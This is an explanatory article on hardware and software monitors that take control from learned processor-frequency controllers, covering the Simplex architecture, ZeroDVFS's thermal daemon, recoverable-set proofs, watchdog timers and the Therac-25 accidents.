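# Hardware watchdogs around learned controllers: thermal cut-offs, fallback governors and re-enable conditions

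## What is a hardware watchdog around a learned controller?

A hardware watchdog around a learned controller is a simple monitor that takes control of a machine away from a trained model when a measured quantity, such as temperature, crosses a fixed limit. In a computer, the model is often a small neural network that picks the processor's clock speed every second or so. The watchdog is useful mainly because a trained model can be wrong in ways that nobody predicted, while comparing a temperature reading with a fixed number is much harder to get wrong.

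A *trip* occurs when the monitor takes control away from the learned controller. A *fallback* then runs the machine, which can be a conventional controller or just a fixed action such as "go to the lowest speed". The learned controller gets control back when a *re-enable condition* holds, usually that the temperature has dropped some way below the limit. The Simplex architecture in control engineering is a general version of this, in which a trusted module switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe one. Processors are a convenient example to study because they overheat, they contain their own temperature sensors, and researchers keep trying to replace their speed rules with learned ones.

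### How power becomes heat

A transistor uses energy when it switches. Atienza, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management*, give the standard formula for this switching power:

P = α · f · C · V²

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance that the circuit charges and discharges, and α is an activity factor that depends on how much of the circuit is switching. The chip also uses power through leakage, because some current flows even through transistors that are off. This leakage power equals the leakage current times the voltage, and the chip draws it whether or not it is doing useful work. Nearly all of the power from switching and leakage becomes heat. Leakage increases with temperature, so a hotter chip draws more power, which heats it further.

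A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, because a faster clock leaves signals less time to settle. Within the normal operating range the relation is roughly linear, so switching power grows with about the cube of the speed. If a chip drops to 80% of its frequency and voltage, its switching power falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. A job then takes 1.25 times as long but uses only 64% of the switching energy. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) uses this tradeoff by changing a processor's voltage and clock speed while it runs.

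Slowing down becomes less worthwhile at the bottom of the speed range, because a slower job leaks power for longer. *HiDVFS* (Pivezhandi, Saifullah and Jannesari, 2026) cites an estimate that leakage can rise from roughly 22% to over 63% of total power when transistor size halves. The best speed for a given job is therefore usually in the middle of the range, and a controller has to find it.

### How Linux picks a clock speed

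In Linux, the fallback is a *governor*, a conventional rule that chooses the clock speed. *CPU Performance Scaling* (Wysocki, 2017), part of the kernel's documentation, describes the standard governors. Two of them ignore the workload. `performance` requests the highest frequency that the current settings allow, and `powersave` requests the lowest.

At regular intervals, typically of around 10 milliseconds, the ondemand governor calculates the fraction of time since its last run that the processor was busy, and sets the frequency in proportion. If this load is above a configurable threshold, it sets the frequency to the maximum instead. The conservative governor estimates load in the same way but changes the frequency in small steps, by default 5% of the maximum, which suits machines with a limited power supply.

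The schedutil governor is the more modern choice, and Wysocki describes it as generally regarded as a replacement for ondemand and conservative. It takes its estimate of utilisation from the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs when, and for ordinary tasks it computes

f = 1.25 · f₀ · util / max

where f₀ is normally the processor's top frequency and util/max is the fraction of its capacity in use. A half-used processor therefore runs at 62.5% of top speed, and one that is 80% used or more runs flat out. (On many Intel machines none of this applies, because a driver called intel_pstate bypasses the governors and uses its own algorithms.)

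None of these five rules refers to temperature. Other parts of the system slow down a chip when it is hot.

### Why researchers train replacements

Load is a crude signal because a processor waiting for data from memory counts as busy. A load-based governor speeds up the processor, but the memory gets no faster. *ZeroDVFS* (Pivezhandi, Banisharif and colleagues, 2026) puts such stalls at more than half of the running time for some workloads.

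Governors can also interfere with each other. Zhang, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance*, ran small language models on Google Pixel 7 and 7 Pro phones, which have separate governors for the CPU, the graphics processor and the memory. They compared all 2,808 combinations of fixed frequencies for the three components with the default governors. The best combination cut the wait for the first piece of output by up to 40.4% while using no more energy. In one longer test, the full response took 42.5 seconds instead of 115. The default governors were slower because they caused a downward spiral. When one processor slows down, the other spends more time waiting, and its governor responds to the waiting as if it were low demand and slows it down too. This is good evidence against the default governors but only indirect evidence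 for learned ones, because the remedy Zhang and colleagues built is a table of good frequencies measured in advance.

*Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (Raj, Perarnau and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good outcomes, and it normally involves a lot of trial and error. To avoid doing that on a live machine, Raj and colleagues trained their controller on 1,291 recorded data points. Once a second, it picks one of 16 power caps between 78 and 165 watts, and it leaves the clock speed to the hardware. Across twelve benchmark programs, the server used 20.2% less energy with the controller than without a cap, and ran 7.5% slower.

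Savings varied widely around the average, from 33.7% on one memory-heavy program to 1.4% on a program that was not in the training data. Raj and colleagues suspect that the second program was too unlike the ones the controller had learned from. Here, unfamiliar input led only to a missed saving. It could do much more harm if the controller can push a chip towards its thermal limit, and a watchdog is meant to guard against that.

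### Two devices with one name

Engineers use "watchdog" for two devices that check different things.

A *watchdog timer* checks whether a program is still running. *The Linux Watchdog driver API*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes it as a hardware circuit that can reset the computer after a software fault. A background program regularly sends the circuit a "still alive" notice. If the program crashes or the kernel hangs, the notices stop, and the circuit restarts the machine when the timer runs out.

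A *limit monitor* checks whether the machine is within bounds by comparing a measured quantity with a fixed threshold. It acts when the quantity crosses the threshold, whatever the software is doing.

A watchdog timer and a limit monitor each catch a fault that the other misses. If a learned controller orders full speed on an overheating chip but sends its "still alive" notice on time, the timer won't fire. If the controller froze an hour ago and left the chip running at a modest speed, the temperature is fine, so the limit monitor won't trip even though the chip has no working controller. The limit monitor is the one that keeps a bad prediction from overheating the processor.

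### The running case: ZeroDVFS

ZeroDVFS, from January 2026, is a learned controller for small embedded computers. It is a useful example because Pivezhandi and colleagues wrote out its safety rules in unusual detail, with numbers. One trained agent chooses how many processor cores to use and at what frequency, and a second ranks the cores by temperature so that work goes to the cooler ones. Both learn partly from synthetic experience generated by an *environment model*, a neural network that predicts how a given setting will affect running time, energy and temperature. This reduces the training they need on real hardware. A large language model also reads the source code of each new program and fills in 13 descriptive features, such as how the program accesses memory, so the system doesn't have to run the program first.

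On its home board, an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, the system finished a standard benchmark in 1.13 seconds using 9.1 millijoules, compared with 5.96 seconds and 75.5 millijoules for a scheduler called Precise. Pivezhandi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is lopsided because Precise also guarantees that tasks meet their deadlines in the worst case. The paper's headline figure of 7.09 times better energy efficiency is harder to interpret because it is relative to Precise in the results section but to the ondemand governor in the conclusion.

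The "zero" in the name refers to moving the system to a new board without first taking any measurements there, but the model's predictions are much less accurate on new boards. Its average error was 10.9% on the TX2, compared with 64.5% on a Jetson Orin NX and 73.2% on a RubikPi, both unfamiliar boards. An error that size puts the prediction for a ten-second job off by about seven seconds. Pivezhandi and colleagues argue that the scheduler only needs to rank the settings correctly, and that the ranking stays mostly correct. The rank correlation between predicted and actual running times was 0.82 on the Orin NX and 0.71 on the RubikPi, where 1 would be a perfect match. This argument is reasonable for choosing the fastest setting, but not for enforcing a temperature limit, which is an absolute number. A model can rank every setting perfectly by temperature while predicting all of them ten degrees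 too low.

So the design adds several layers of protection.

The crudest layer caps the controller at half the maximum frequency and half the cores for the first 10 to 20 training episodes on a new board. Halving the frequency halves a core's switching power at constant voltage, and cuts it to an eighth if the voltage is halved too. During these episodes, the training reward also starts to penalise heat at 40 °C instead of the usual 50 °C, and the controller stops trying random actions. The caps are meant to prevent even a model that badly underestimates the temperature from running the board fast enough to cause damage.

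The next check measures the model's uncertainty. Before applying an action, the system runs the environment model ten times with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. If the spread of the ten predictions exceeds a threshold (the paper's suggested value is 0.15), the system rejects the prediction, logs it, and lets the ondemand governor make that one decision. Otherwise, it applies the action. The ondemand governor also takes over if the model fails to produce an answer.

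The layer that Pivezhandi and colleagues call a watchdog is a limit monitor. It is a daemon, meaning a program that runs permanently in the background, and whether that counts as hardware is open to argument. Every 100 milliseconds it reads the chip's thermal sensors, independently of anything the learned controller decides. The controller needs 358 milliseconds per decision, so the daemon gets at least three looks at the temperature in that time. Its rules are short:

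| Temperature | What the daemon does |
|---|---|
| Any core above 60 °C | Sends all cores to minimum frequency at once |
| Above 65 °C | Switches to the powersave governor and logs a critical event |
| Below 50 °C, after a trip | Gives control back to the learned controller |

Between 50 and 60 °C, which controller is active depends on what happened before. At 55 °C, a chip that is warming up runs under the learned controller, while one that is cooling down after a trip runs under the fallback. This ten-degree gap, the *hysteresis band*, keeps control from flipping back and forth around a single threshold.

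The paper explains the 60 °C figure as ten degrees below the temperature at which the TX2 slows itself down to avoid overheating. The appendix gives that temperature as 70 °C, but the main text gives it as 50 °C. They can't both be right, and the safety margin depends on which is correct.

The caps are meant to be temporary. The frequency cap rises to 65% of the maximum after 5 measured samples from the new board and to 80% after 10. After 20, all the early restrictions are lifted and the learned controller can use the full range. However, the system only moves to the next stage if the model's prediction error is below 50%. In the paper, the error after 20 samples was still 62.3% on the Orin NX and 67.2% on the RubikPi, so neither new board would have met this condition on schedule. An appendix reports errors of 15.8% and 22.1% after 50 samples. If the rule works as written, the caps should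 stay on well past the twentieth sample.

None of these conditions on prediction quality applies to the daemon, so Pivezhandi and colleagues write that it provides "guaranteed thermal protection regardless of RL [reinforcement learning] prediction accuracy". Their conclusion is more reserved and lists "thermal safety proofs with fail-safe mechanisms" as future work.

The paper also lists uses for which the system is unsuitable. These include safety-critical systems with hard deadlines, such as car brake controllers, medical devices and aircraft electronics; machines that mix critical and non-critical tasks, where the critical ones need guaranteed timing; software that needs formal certification under real-time standards such as AUTOSAR for cars or DO-178C for aircraft; and systems that run on a fixed timetable. The system is also too slow for fast control loops. It takes 358 milliseconds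 per decision, while a drone's flight controller may have to act every 1 to 10 milliseconds. Rewriting it in a faster programming language might bring the decision time below 10 milliseconds, but nobody has tested this projection on the real system. The system is suited to work that can tolerate an occasional delay, such as processing video on a phone, combining readings from networked sensors, or running analytics in the background.

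## How can a bound hold when the controller's predictions are wrong?

A bound can hold even when the learned controller's predictions are wrong, because it comes from the monitor, the fallback and a few physical facts about the machine, none of which depends on those predictions. Control engineers worked this out in the 1990s. Pivezhandi and colleagues claim that ZeroDVFS's temperature daemon protects the board however inaccurate the learned controller's predictions are. Those predictions were far off on new boards.

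Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, Bubble Sort, always works, and they also have a much faster program that nobody can verify. They run the fast program first, but only allow it to rearrange the list, not to add, change or delete items. A check then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

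A physical machine is harder to protect than a list because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct, and no backup program can undo the command's physical effects. Sha therefore requires only that each command leave the machine in a state that the simple controller can still handle, even if the command is incorrect.

### The Simplex architecture

This design is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it so that factories could replace control software while the machines were running. The standard protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, which works badly for upgrades. With three computers, upgrading one has no effect because the other two outvote it, while upgrading two means that a bug in the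 new version can determine the result.

Sha and colleagues proposed judging a controller by what happens to the machine instead of comparing its outputs with other controllers'. They divided the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (in which something gets damaged or someone gets hurt) and hazardous states in between. A new controller can behave quite differently from the old one as long as the machine stays well away from the mishap states.

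To demonstrate this, they used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the design to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductor wafers.

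Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe its three parts:

- The *advanced controller* normally runs the machine. Engineers choose it for performance and do not have to verify it.
- The *baseline controller* is simpler, and engineers certify in advance that it keeps the machine within a safe region.
- The *decision module*, which engineers also certify, checks the machine's state at regular intervals. It switches to the baseline controller if the machine could leave the safe region before the next check.

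In a processor with a hardware watchdog, these are the learned controller, the fallback and the limit monitor.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

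Engineers still use Simplex for learned controllers because they can't yet fully verify realistic learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases run-time protection on Simplex for the same reason.

### The recoverable set

A machine can be within its limits and still be certain to exceed them. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

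*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines the two sets of states that a monitor has to distinguish. The *admissible* states are those that satisfy all the limits. The *recoverable set* contains only admissible states, and if the fallback takes over in any state in this set, the machine stays in the set forever.

For the car, the admissible states are those in which it hasn't reached the wall. If the fallback is to brake with deceleration a, the recoverable states are those in which the speed v and the distance d to the wall satisfy

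v² ≤ 2ad

A car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop with good brakes (a = 8 m/s²) and more with worse ones, so the recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. Mehmood and colleagues therefore design their fallback to move towards safety as fast as possible, which lets the advanced controller keep running for longer.

Phan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to battery charge, rather than distance, in a small ground rover. The rover can keep exploring as long as it has enough charge to get back to the last power station it visited, and its fallback is to turn round and go there.

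Finding the recoverable set is easy for a car and a wall, but it can be hard for a machine with many interacting parts. One method is to find a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If this quantity starts below a certain level, it stays below that level. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) used this method for a pendulum. Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier certificates, a related kind of proof that the machine can't cross a certain boundary. Hobbs and colleagues also describe simulating the fallback at run time, which avoids calculating the whole set in advance but requires a good model of the machine. These methods often find only part of the recoverable set, which is safe but makes the monitor switch earlier than it has to.

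### The proof

The monitor takes control away when the *forward switching condition* is true, meaning that some action available to the learned controller could take the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. According to Mehmood and colleagues, a common way to implement this is to multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the time between checks. The product is a safety margin, and the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the machine is within that margin of the recoverable set's edge.

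Suppose the machine starts in the recoverable set. The proof that it never breaks its limits uses induction to show that if the machine is in the set at one check, it is still there at the next.

Take any check at which the machine is in the recoverable set. There are two possibilities:

- **The learned controller stays in charge.** The monitor allows this only when the switching condition is false, so no available action can take the machine out of the set before the next check.
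- **The fallback is in charge.** By the definition of the recoverable set, the fallback keeps the machine inside it.

Either way, the machine is still in the set at the next check, and the same reasoning applies to every later check. Every state in the set is within the limits, so the machine never breaks them.

Mehmood and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of machines, such as a flock of robots, in which each machine has its own monitor and fallback. In Hobbs and colleagues' version, the monitor calculates the result of the action the controller proposes instead of assuming the worst one. This causes fewer switches, but the monitor needs access to the proposed action and a model of its effects, neither of which a temperature threshold requires.

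This proof does not depend on the learned controller's accuracy, because the switching condition already allows for the worst action available. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller". Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the learned controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

A bound can hold even when the controller is an unconscious human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

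### The example board

A small invented circuit board makes it possible to put numbers on the argument. Its temperature T follows the equation

C · dT/dt = P − (T − Tₐ)/R

Here P is the power that the chip turns into heat, and Tₐ is the temperature of the surrounding air. The heat capacity C is the energy needed to warm the board by one degree. The thermal resistance R is how many degrees above the air temperature the board settles for each watt. In this equation, the board warms up when the chip produces more heat than the air carries away.

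| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Thermal resistance R | 4 °C/W |
| Heat capacity C | 5 J/°C |
| Ambient temperature Tₐ | 25 °C |
| Power P | 3 to 20 W |
| Temperature limit | 70 °C |
| Trip threshold | 65 °C |
| Re-enable threshold | 50 °C |

At constant power, the temperature settles at T = Tₐ + RP, where dT/dt is zero. This is 25 + 4 × 20 = 105 °C at full power and 25 + 4 × 3 = 37 °C at minimum power. A learned controller that keeps the board at full power would therefore take it 35 degrees past its limit. The time constant R × C is 20 seconds, so the gap between the current and final temperatures shrinks by about 63% every 20 seconds.

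The fallback is to go to minimum power. With P = 3, the equation becomes dT/dt = (37 − T)/20, which is negative at every temperature above 37 °C. The fallback can therefore take over at any temperature up to 70 °C without breaking the limit, so on this board every admissible state is recoverable. The car was different because it had momentum, whereas the board starts to cool as soon as the power drops. (The equation treats the board as a single lump. On a real device, a battery near the chip could go on warming for a while after the chip slows down, so a limit on the battery's temperature would need more margin.)

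The monitor must also act in time. At full power, dT/dt = (105 − T)/20, so the temperature rises by 2 °C per second at the 65 °C trip threshold and more slowly above it. The board takes 20 · ln(40/35), or about 2.7 seconds, to heat from 65 °C to 70 °C.

Suppose the monitor reads the temperature every 0.1 seconds, as ZeroDVFS's daemon does, and the power drops at most 0.2 seconds after the reading. At a maximum heating rate of 2 °C per second, the board can heat up by at most 0.6 °C after crossing the 65 °C threshold, so it peaks at 65.6 °C or lower. If the sensor reads up to 2 °C too low, the peak is at most 67.6 °C. These limits hold for any sequence of power settings the learned controller could choose. They also hold after the controller regains control at 50 °C, because the board has to pass the same threshold again on its way up.

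### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on six assumptions, each of which fails at some point on the example board. Each figure below is for a change in one condition, with the others held fixed.

| Assumption | What breaks the bound on the example board |
|---|---|
| The sensor's error has a known maximum | A sensor that reads 5 °C low, so that the trip comes only at 70 °C |
| The delay from reading to action has a known maximum | A delay of more than 2.7 seconds at full power |
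| The heating rate has a known maximum | A chip that can draw 40 W, which goes from 65 to 70 °C in 0.9 seconds, if the monitor takes longer than that |
| The fallback cools the board from every state it inherits | A fallback that keeps drawing more than 11.25 W, which settles above 70 °C |
| The ambient temperature has a known maximum | Air above 58 °C, in which even minimum power ends up above 70 °C |
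| The learned controller can't block the switch | A controller that can keep the power at 20 W after the trip |

Three of these concern the design of the computer system and match three properties that Sha says engineers must verify. *Protection* means that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part. *Timeliness* means that the simple part runs on time, and *fault tolerance* means that it works correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. The 1995 design by Sha and colleagues addressed the first two partly through a "safety unit", which could handle all communication with the machine's devices. Engineers could give this unit a higher priority than the ordinary software so that a runaway program couldn't use up its processor time.

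The assumption that the fallback will cool the chip is easy to overlook. A governor that responds to load may keep a busy chip at top speed, so returning to the normal governor after a trip may not cool it.

The assumptions about the sensor, the heating rate and the air are claims about the physical world, so software verification cannot establish them. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer applies when a real machine differs significantly from the model in the proof. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change how the machine behaves, and the original fallback may not work on the changed machine. If a loose heat sink raised the example board's thermal resistance from 4 to 20 °C/W, the board would reach 85 °C even at minimum power, so it would overheat even though the monitor tripped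 correctly.

Even on an undamaged board, the equation is only approximate, because leakage makes a hot chip draw more power. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) gives a measured example.

A linear thermal model predicted that a fanless Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, would level off at 81 °C in one operating state when the surrounding air was 31 °C. The measured temperature was 88 to 89 °C. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* attributes the gap to leakage and puts the model's breakdown point at an ambient temperature of 27 °C.

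An error of seven or eight degrees would exceed the example board's five-degree margin. However, the proof only requires the chip to draw at most 20 W under the learned controller and at most 3 W under the fallback, so the power can vary within those limits. The bound still holds if engineers measure both figures on a hot chip, so that they include leakage at 70 °C.

### Why a confidence check gives a weaker guarantee

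A controller can also guard against bad predictions by acting only on those with low estimated uncertainty. ZeroDVFS does this with its dropout check, but ten runs of the same network can give similar predictions that are all wrong.

Suppose engineers trained the model on data from when the example board had a working fan. The fan has since failed, but none of the model's inputs show this. All ten runs predict that the board will settle at around 55 °C at full power, so the confidence check passes every time and the board heats towards 105 °C. A limit monitor still trips about 14 seconds after a cold start, because it responds to the measured temperature.

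Errors like this can also be deliberate. Nesti and colleagues note that an attacker can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence by changing its input too slightly for a human to notice.

A more careful check uses real data to measure how wrong the model tends to be. In *HiDVFS*, Pivezhandi and colleagues add a guard that predicts how long a task will take under a proposed setting and rejects the setting if an upper bound on that time is too high. To set the bound's margin, they test the predictor on data it hasn't seen and make the margin wide enough to cover a chosen share of the cases. In tests on three boards, the actual coverage was close to the requested 90, 95 or 99%. The same method could also be used to bound temperature.

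They state that this is not a hard guarantee. At 99% coverage and one decision per second, about 36 outcomes an hour would fall outside the bound, though not all would break a limit. The percentages also apply only to conditions like those in the calibration data, which do not include a broken fan.

The bound has to come from the limit monitor, but confidence checks are still useful alongside it. They can reject a doubtful setting before the chip heats up, while the monitor acts only after the temperature rises.

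### What accuracy still determines

Prediction accuracy determines how often the monitor trips, and so how much of the learned controller's benefit remains. The example board can run indefinitely at just under 10 W without tripping the monitor, since 25 °C + 4 °C/W × 10 W = 65 °C. A good controller might hold it at 8.75 W, where it settles at 60 °C.

A bad controller might set the power to 20 W whenever it is in charge. The board then heats from 50 to 65 °C in 6.4 seconds, the cut-off trips, and the board takes 15.3 seconds to cool back to 50 °C, so the bad controller is in charge 29% of the time. If all the power is switching power, which grows with the cube of the speed, the chip averages about 67% of its top speed. Under the good controller it runs at a steady 76%. The board stays below 70 °C under both controllers, but the bad one slows the chip and makes the board's temperature swing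 by 15 degrees every 22 seconds.

Overestimating the temperature doesn't cause trips. If a controller wrongly predicts that every setting above 3 W will overheat the board, it will keep the chip at its lowest speed, and the monitor will never intervene.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how much a safety mechanism interferes by counting the seconds or time steps its fallback spends in control. In a 50-second simulation of 15 flocking robots, Mehmood and colleagues found that the robots spent an average of 2.47% of the time under their fallback. Without the monitors, the robots came too close to each other several times before the flock settled. This shows that a fallback can provide protection while rarely taking control when the main controller is usually right, but the main controller here used hand-written flocking rules. A learned controller on an unfamiliar board could trigger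 the fallback much more often.

A cautious monitor sometimes switches to the safe controller when the complex one would have been fine. Researchers have tried to reduce these unnecessary switches by letting the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception, the part of an autonomous system that interprets sensor data.

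## Does the monitor have to be separate hardware?

A monitor doesn't have to be separate hardware to catch a bad prediction. A few lines in the controller's own program can compare a temperature with a fixed limit. But if the monitor shares a program, an operating system, a sensor or a power supply with the learned controller, one fault in the shared part can disable both. Separate hardware costs more, but it removes several of these shared parts at once.

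The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987 (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993). The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode used a beam about a hundred times stronger, with a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if these parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

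During two treatments at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator corrected a mistyped mode within about eight seconds, too quickly for the Therac-25's software to register the change properly. Both times the machine delivered a massive overdose, and both patients died. A physicist later found the same bug in the Therac-20's software, but on that machine it had only blown fuses.

### What each design survives

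The table below compares six kinds of monitor, starting with the one that shares the most with the learned controller. *Starvation* means other programs take all the processor time. *Compromise* means an attacker has administrator rights on the controller's operating system. A *lost actuator path* means the monitor's usual way of acting has failed, for example because a driver no longer changes the clock speed. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture.

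| Monitor | Controller crash | Starvation | Kernel fault | Compromise | Sensor fault | Lost actuator path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in the same program | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Daemon on the same processor | Yes | Only with top priority | No | No | No | No |
| Partition under a hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the hypervisor holds | Only with a second sensor | Only with a second path |
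| Separate microcontroller or FPGA | Yes | Yes | Yes | If attackers can't reprogram it | Only with its own sensor | Only with its own power switch |
| Fixed comparator on the chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | If software can't change its settings | Only with a second sensor | If it can cut the power |
| Thermal fuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it sits close to the heat | Yes |

Adding a processor doesn't protect against a sensor fault if both processors read the same sensor, because both get the same wrong reading. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had this problem. After the first overdose in Tyler, its display showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units ordered, because the beam was too strong for the dose sensors to measure.

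### A monitor on the same operating system

A check inside the controller's program adds almost no overhead, but it stops when the program stops. If the program hangs with the cores at full speed, nothing reads the temperature. On the example board, a three-second hang at full power could be enough to exceed the temperature limit.

ZeroDVFS's daemon is a separate program, so it keeps running if the controller crashes. The daemon reads the temperature from files that the Linux kernel fills in, and it needs the same kernel to slow down the cores. If the kernel hangs, the daemon gets no readings and no processor time. Pivezhandi and colleagues' term for it, "hardware-level watchdog", is therefore misleading.

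Other tasks could also starve the daemon of processor time. Pivezhandi and colleagues ran their experiments at high priority under Linux's FIFO real-time scheduler, which lets a task keep its core until it has to wait for something, yields the core, or is preempted by a higher-priority task. If tasks like this filled every core, a daemon with ordinary priority might not run every 100 milliseconds, though Linux can reserve a small share of each second for ordinary programs, which would shorten the wait. Giving the daemon the highest real-time priority would largely solve this.

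The daemon and the learned controller also use the same controls. ZeroDVFS sets the speed of each core through a maximum-frequency setting in the kernel, which any program with administrator rights can change. After a trip, only the controller's own code stops it from changing the setting again. The bound on the example board assumed that the controller can't block the switch, but here a bug in the controller could break that assumption.

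The Linux kernel's *Generic Thermal Sysfs driver How To* describes a debugging function that sets an emulated temperature. On a kernel that includes it, an attacker with administrator rights could make a hot chip look cool to the daemon.

The daemon's guarantee therefore covers bad predictions by the controller and little else. This is consistent with the claim that the daemon works however inaccurate those predictions are.

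### Watchdog timers that check more than a heartbeat

A watchdog timer can compensate for some of the daemon's weaknesses. The daemon sends the timer a "still alive" notice after each temperature reading, and if the readings stop, the timer restarts the board.

A basic watchdog timer can fail to detect a program stuck in a loop if the loop includes the signal that resets the timer. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, written by an engineer at the chip maker Renesas and published in *In Compliance*, describes two stricter designs.

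A *windowed* watchdog timer treats a notice as an error if it arrives too early or too late. If no notice arrives by a final limit, the timer resets the system. Designers can also have the timer count small errors and reset the system only when enough accumulate, so that one slow cycle doesn't trigger a reset.

A *question-and-answer* watchdog timer also tests whether the program ran the right steps. It sends the processor a number, which the processor must transform in a prescribed way and return within the window. One common version uses four questions in sequence. An engineer could tie one answer to each stage of a control loop, such as reading the sensor, choosing a speed, checking it and applying it. If the program skipped the check, the sequence of answers would be wrong.

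Even this timer can't detect a bad decision if the code ran in the right order and on time.

Learned controllers can also make the window hard to set. ZeroDVFS normally takes 358 milliseconds per decision, but its first decision on a new program takes 3.5 to 8 seconds because it waits for a large language model. A window tight enough to catch a stall in ordinary decisions would restart the board whenever a new program arrived. The designers would have to move the language-model call out of the loop that the timer monitors.

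The timer needs to be independent too. A timer that runs on the processor's clock stops when that clock stops, and one that shares the processor's power supply can fail in the same voltage dip. In Compliance therefore recommends a separate clock, a reliable power supply and a position off the processor chip. It also gives an example of a timer with two outputs, where the first reacts to a stalled process after 100 milliseconds and the second can cut the power after 500 milliseconds if the system is still stuck. Half a second is short enough for the example board, which heats up by at most 1 °C in that time after reaching its trip threshold.

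### Two domains on one chip

A hypervisor provides more separation without a second chip. It is software that runs beneath the operating systems and divides one machine's cores, memory and devices among them. Nesti and colleagues used one called CLARE to build a Simplex system on a single AMD chip.

In CLARE's pendulum setup, the learned controller ran under Linux on three of the chip's processor cores. The monitor and a conventional controller ran on the fourth, under a small real-time operating system, which runs tasks on a predictable schedule. CLARE also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, which limits how much heavy work under Linux can slow down the monitor and the conventional controller.

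The safe side controls all the devices involved in balancing the pendulum. It reads the angle sensors, sends the pendulum's state to the neural network, receives the network's command and determines what reaches the motor. Linux has no direct access to the motor, so the learned controller can't block the switch.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and has priority over the control task, which runs every 4 milliseconds. It checks whether the pendulum is still in a recoverable state and whether a fresh command has arrived from Linux. If the network crashes, the Linux kernel hangs or a command arrives too late, the monitor detects no fresh command and the conventional controller takes over.

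Nesti and colleagues timed 10,000 control cycles. The steps on the safe side took less than 4 microseconds each. The round trip to the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived only 0.02 milliseconds before the end of the 4-millisecond period. Longer delays than those in this sample are possible. A late answer should reduce performance but not safety, because the monitor checks for it.

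To decide whether the pendulum is recoverable, the monitor combines its two angles and two angular speeds, written x, into a single instability index:

xᵀPx < 1

P is a fixed matrix, chosen to make the region that satisfies this condition as large as possible while containing only states from which the conventional controller can recover. The region is an ellipsoid around the upright position. To test it, Nesti and colleagues simulated states on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the conventional controller failed to recover. They acknowledge that such sampling can't provide an absolute guarantee.

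Nesti and colleagues also acknowledge that their monitor can switch too late. It checks the pendulum's current state, so it switches only after the pendulum has left the ellipsoid. By then, a single bad command could have taken the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it can't recover. They write that to guarantee stability, the monitor would have to predict the state one step ahead. They left this out because time and computing resources were tight, the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

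Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds, so the shortage of time is not an obvious obstacle, though simulating the pendulum's motion would take longer. The size of the ellipsoid is a better argument, because the space between the ellipsoid and the true boundary acts as a safety margin, like the example board's five degrees. The board's margin is based on a calculation, but Nesti and colleagues give none for the pendulum, so its margin is based on testing.

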